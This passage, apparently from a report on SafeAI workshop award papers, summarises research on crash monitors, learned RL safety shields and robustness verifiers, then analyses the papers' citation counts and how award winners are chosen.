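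The researchers ran a driving program in simulated towns and recorded the camera images, its actions and whether it crashed. A network learned from 18,000 of these examples to label each combination of image and action as safe or unsafe. In a real car, an "unsafe" label would trigger a fallback such as pulling over. The test used 9,000 examples from towns the network had not seen, a third of them unsafe. One version of the network received a single moment from three cameras, and the other received a sequence of ten moments.

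| Version and conditions | Accuracy | Share of unsafe cases caught |
|---|---|---|
| Single moment | 80% | 57% |
| Single moment, with missed crashes penalised twice as heavily | 81% | 68% |
| Sequence of ten | 88% | 74% |
| Sequence of ten, smaller test in clear weather | 88% | 75% |
| Sequence of ten, rain | 78% | 45% |

The second column matters more, because always answering "safe" would be 67% accurate. The sequence helped, since a single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. But even the best version missed about 780 of the 3,000 unsafe cases, and in rain it missed more than half. It also took ten times as long to answer, which is a serious drawback for a system meant to prevent crashes.

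Nair and colleagues also tried to make the monitor recognise unfamiliar conditions. They randomly switched off parts of the network and measured how much its repeated predictions varied. In rain, the single-moment version's accuracy fell from 80% to 62%. Its measured uncertainty rose, as it should, but only from 0.016 to 0.021, which is a small increase for such a large loss of accuracy. Repeating the predictions also made the network about ten times slower. The results are much stronger evidence for adding motion to a crash monitor than for relying on such a monitor.

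Stefan Kugele of the Technical University of Munich, a co-author of the 2019 proposal, was on the 2021 program committee listed by Espinoza and colleagues. Kugele may well have stayed out of the decision on this paper. Co-authors of all three earlier winning papers were also on the committee.

The 2022 winner, *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021), applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A "shield" checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if it could lead somewhere unsafe. Shields usually rely on a hand-written model of the environment, which is slow to write and easy to get wrong. In this paper, the agent learns the model instead. The shield uses it to simulate 10 or 20 short futures after each proposed action. If too many of them contain a safety violation,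 the shield looks for a safer action, and picks an action at random if it finds none.

If the shield is switched on too early, the untrained model may label everything as unsafe. The shield then stops the agent from exploring, and the model never gets the experience it needs to improve. He and colleagues therefore switched the shield on gradually, which helped their agents collect more reward early in training.

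They tested it in two simple games. In a grid world with forbidden squares, the shielded agent committed 0.30 violations per episode on a fixed grid, against 2.25 without a shield. On grids that changed, it committed 4.5, against 33.7 without a shield. An older kind of shield, which looks ahead using the game's own program, allowed no violations, but its agent earned less reward on both kinds of grid. In the other game, a car with controls that sometimes stuck had to stop at the edge of a cliff. When the controls stuck half the time, the new shield had the fewest violations, but the differences between the averages were small compared with the variation between runs. When the controls rarely stuck, these three agents all avoided the cliff, and the unshielded one earned the most reward.

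The learned model has two drawbacks. Unlike older shields, this shield can't come with a mathematical proof of safety, because it is only as good as what the agent has learned. The agent also has to break the rules during training to learn what a violation looks like. On the changing grids it did so about 14,000 times, only 8% less often than the unshielded agent. Such violations are acceptable in a simulator but not on most real machines, so the method best suits agents that can do their early learning in simulation.

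### Comparing tools that prove robustness

Changing an image very slightly can make a neural network misclassify it. Verifiers are programs that try either to prove that no change up to a given size can do this to a particular image, or to find a change that does. Developers had mostly tested their verifiers on different networks, so it was hard to know which to use. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in CPU-based Local Robustness Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues ran five verifiers on the same 79 networks, with 100 images for each network. Each verifier had one hour and a single processor core per image. The experiments took 1.69 years of computing time.

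No verifier was best everywhere. On the most common type of network, the results out of 2,500 problems per dataset were:

| Verifier | Solved, handwritten digits (MNIST) | Solved, small colour photos (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Verinet | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | 358 | 307 |

A problem counts as solved when the verifier either proves the network robust or finds a change that fools it. König and colleagues recommended running several verifiers side by side. With half an hour each, Neurify and Verinet together solved 963 of the photo problems, 5% more than the 915 that Neurify solved alone in a full hour. The best pair on the digit problems gained only 1%.

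Some of the differences have causes other than the algorithms. For example, most of Neurify's failures on digits involved networks whose input format it could not read, which a programmer could presumably fix. The verifiers did much worse on networks outside the most common type. Verinet solved most of the digit problems for two of the other types, but no verifier solved any photo problems for those outside the most common type.

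Across all categories, at least one verifier solved 4,027 of the 7,900 problems, or 51%. The rest remained unsolved after an hour with each suitable tool, even though these networks are tiny by the standards of commercial AI. The 51% figure is probably the most important number in the paper for anyone hoping to certify AI systems by proof. The study left out verifiers that use graphics processors, but *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, a later paper by König, Bosman and colleagues, found no single best tool among those either.

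### What the winners have in common

All six papers treat a neural network as a component that will sometimes fail, and look for ways to detect the failure or allow for it. Driving is a recurring example, from doctored stop signs to the car on the cliff. The three papers that participants chose also deal with uncertainty about what a network perceives, while the chairs' two choices are closer to formal methods, the mathematical checking of software.

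None of the six winning papers is about law, ethics or much more capable AI, although SafeAI invited such work and included it in the main sessions. The 2021 sessions, for example, included Hal Ashton's paper on lessons for reinforcement learning from criminal and civil law, and one by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak on agents that can modify themselves. One such talk, Eckersley's, was a candidate for the award in 2019.

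Six winning papers are too few to show that SafeAI preferred engineering. If a quarter of the candidates had been about these other subjects and the winners had been chosen at random, there would still have been an 18% chance that none of them won. The full list of candidates for each year would be better evidence, because it would show whether such papers lost the vote or were rarely candidates.

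## How often SafeAI papers are cited and used

The first award winner, a paper on activation clustering by Chen and colleagues, has many citations for a workshop paper. AMiner, a Chinese database of academic papers, lists 741, but the count is undated. Chen and colleagues posted the preprint on 9 November 2018, so 741 citations would mean about 180 a year if counted at the end of 2022, or about 90 a year if counted at the end of 2026.

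This one number can't show whether the winner was cited more than other SafeAI papers. A fair comparison needs citation counts from the same database on the same day. Databases cover different material. Google Scholar, for example, usually gives higher counts than Scopus because it includes more theses, preprints and reports.

### What goes into a citation count

Citation databases use software to match each reference in a paper to a record of the work it cites. This is easiest when a work has one title and one DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. Many SafeAI papers are harder to match because arXiv gives each preprint its own DOI, CEUR-WS gives a URN to the whole volume, and authors sometimes change their papers' titles.

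*DPatch*, a 2019 SafeAI paper, describes an image patch that makes object-detection software mislabel what is in a scene. Liu and colleagues (2018) posted the first version nearly eight months before the workshop and the fourth about three months after it. The title changed from *DPatch: Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Patches* to *DPatch: An Adversarial Patch Attack on Object Detectors*, so a database could treat the versions as two works and split the citations. The preprint of *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) is easier to match with its workshop version because it names the SafeAI proceedings at the top of the first page.

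The 2023 winner, a workshop paper by König and colleagues, shows how much the choice of version can matter. A year after it came out, they published a 53-page article in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* with a different title and eight verifiers instead of five.

If 10 papers cite only the workshop version, 35 cite only the journal article and 5 cite both, a database that keeps the versions separate would list 15 citations for the workshop paper, and one that merges them would list 50. Adding the separate counts of 15 and 40 would give 55, because five papers would be counted twice. The merged figure is better for judging the whole project, but it is too high for judging the workshop paper, since some of the 50 papers may cite results that appear only in the journal article.

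A paper from 2019 has had four more years to collect citations than one from 2023, so comparisons should only include papers from the same year. Even then, a preprint can give one paper more time to be cited. *DPatch* was online five months before the activation clustering paper, although both appeared at the same workshop.

Researchers also cite their own work. Some SafeAI teams came back with follow-up papers, as Nair did in 2021 with a test of the 2019 crash monitor. Henne and Roscher, who co-wrote a 2020 winning paper on uncertainty, also co-wrote a 2021 paper on whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy. It is proper for a follow-up to cite the original, but that doesn't show that anyone outside the team used the idea. A citation also isn't always an endorsement, since researchers often cite an older method to show that theirs performs better.

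### Comparing winners with other papers

The best comparison for the 2019 winner is probably *DPatch*. The programme on CSER's page lists both in the session on adversarial machine learning, so they had similar potential readers. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* is a worse match because it was a poster about ethical principles, and people who write about AI policy could cite it without ever reading a paper on backdoors. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* was a candidate for the award, so it allows a comparison with a runner-up, but it is a survey and offers no new defence for others to test.

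The subjects differ even more in later years. The 2021 programme by Espinoza and colleagues includes the winning paper on crash prediction and *DeepFakesON-Phys*, which detects fake videos by estimating a person's heart rate. In 2023, according to Pedroza and colleagues, the other full papers included *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*. A large difference in citations between one of these papers and that year's winner could simply reflect how many people work on each subject.

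The proceedings also leave out some of the non-winners. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2020* lists 12 session papers and 12 posters, although the committee accepted 13 full papers and 15 posters. For 2022, dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022* lists 14 technical session papers and 10 posters, compared with 18 and 12 accepted. Only the 2023 list, dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2023*, matches the chairs' figure of 28 papers. Authors who kept a paper out of the volume may have hoped to publish it in a journal or at a bigger conference. If so, the missing papers could include some of the most cited, and leaving them out would make the winners look more highly cited, relative to the other papers, than they were.

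### Do awards and review scores predict citations?

Larger studies suggest that papers that win best paper awards tend to be cited more than those that don't. *Peer-Selected "Best Papers"* (2015), by Jacques Wainer, Michael Eckmann and Anderson Rocha, compared best papers with other papers from the same computing conferences, using citation counts from Scopus for 12 conferences and from Google Scholar for another 17. The best paper had more citations than a non-winner in 72% of comparisons in the Scopus data and 78% in the Google Scholar data, compared with the 50% expected by chance. About half of the best papers were among the 10% most cited at their conference that year.

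SafeAI has too few winners to repeat this test. Suppose each of the six were compared with one randomly chosen non-winner from its year. If the award had nothing to do with citations, five or more winners would still have more citations than their counterparts 11% of the time. Only six out of six would be fairly convincing, since that would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But if each SafeAI winner had a 72% chance of being cited more, as in the Scopus data, all six would be cited more only 14% of the time, so the test would usually miss a real effect of that size. Using every non-winner would make the comparison less dependent on luck, but there would still be only six winners.

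Even six out of six would not show that the award caused the citations. Voters may have chosen papers that people would have cited anyway. A certificate from a small workshop probably brings a paper few new readers, and the activation clustering paper went online 11 weeks before the first SafeAI meeting.

Review scores, which decided SafeAI's shortlists from 2021, look like a weaker guide to citations. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2014 its program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees review the same 166 submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 and both accepted the same 22, so each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

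Cortes and Lawrence returned to the data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and estimated that half of the variation in reviewers' quality scores was subjective. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between the scores and citations over the following seven years. Among rejected papers that they could trace to a later publication, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

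This is discouraging for a shortlist based on scores, because every paper on it has already been accepted. But SafeAI was much less selective than NeurIPS, so its accepted papers probably varied more in quality, and the scores may have separated them better. The voters also heard the talks before choosing a winner. The study by Wainer and colleagues is a closer comparison for the award, although a vote at a small workshop may work less well than the selection at an established conference.

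### Software and later research

Apart from the award, activation clustering had the advantage of being easy for other people to run. Chen and colleagues released it through IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them, where it is called ActivationDefence. Someone testing a new defence can therefore compare it with activation clustering without writing the older method from scratch, which probably explains some of the citations.

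*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density Based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* describes activation clustering as one of the earliest and most popular methods of its kind. Activation clustering also helped inspire research on backdoors in networks that process tabular data, where triggers can show up as unusually strong paths through the network. Later researchers have improved on it, including Schulth and colleagues (2022), whose method in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* consistently performed better.

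The 2023 winner, by contrast, has been used mostly in its authors' own later work. König and colleagues presented the longer version at NeurIPS in 2024, and it became a chapter of König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025). The earlier paper on CEUR-WS evidently did not prevent a journal from publishing the extended study. Authors who want to do the same have a better case if they add substantial new experiments, as this team did.

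Some papers that did not win a best paper award have also been useful to other researchers. Zeng and colleagues' poster introduced a project that collects and links AI principles from governments, companies and research institutes. Researchers have since used the project's data to study AI ethics across cultures and found a good deal of agreement between the principles.

In 2020, Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley had a SafeAI poster on SafeLife, a set of simulated environments for testing whether AI agents cause unwanted side effects. John Burden and two of the workshop's chairs used SafeLife to run the experiments for their 2021 SafeAI poster on side effects.
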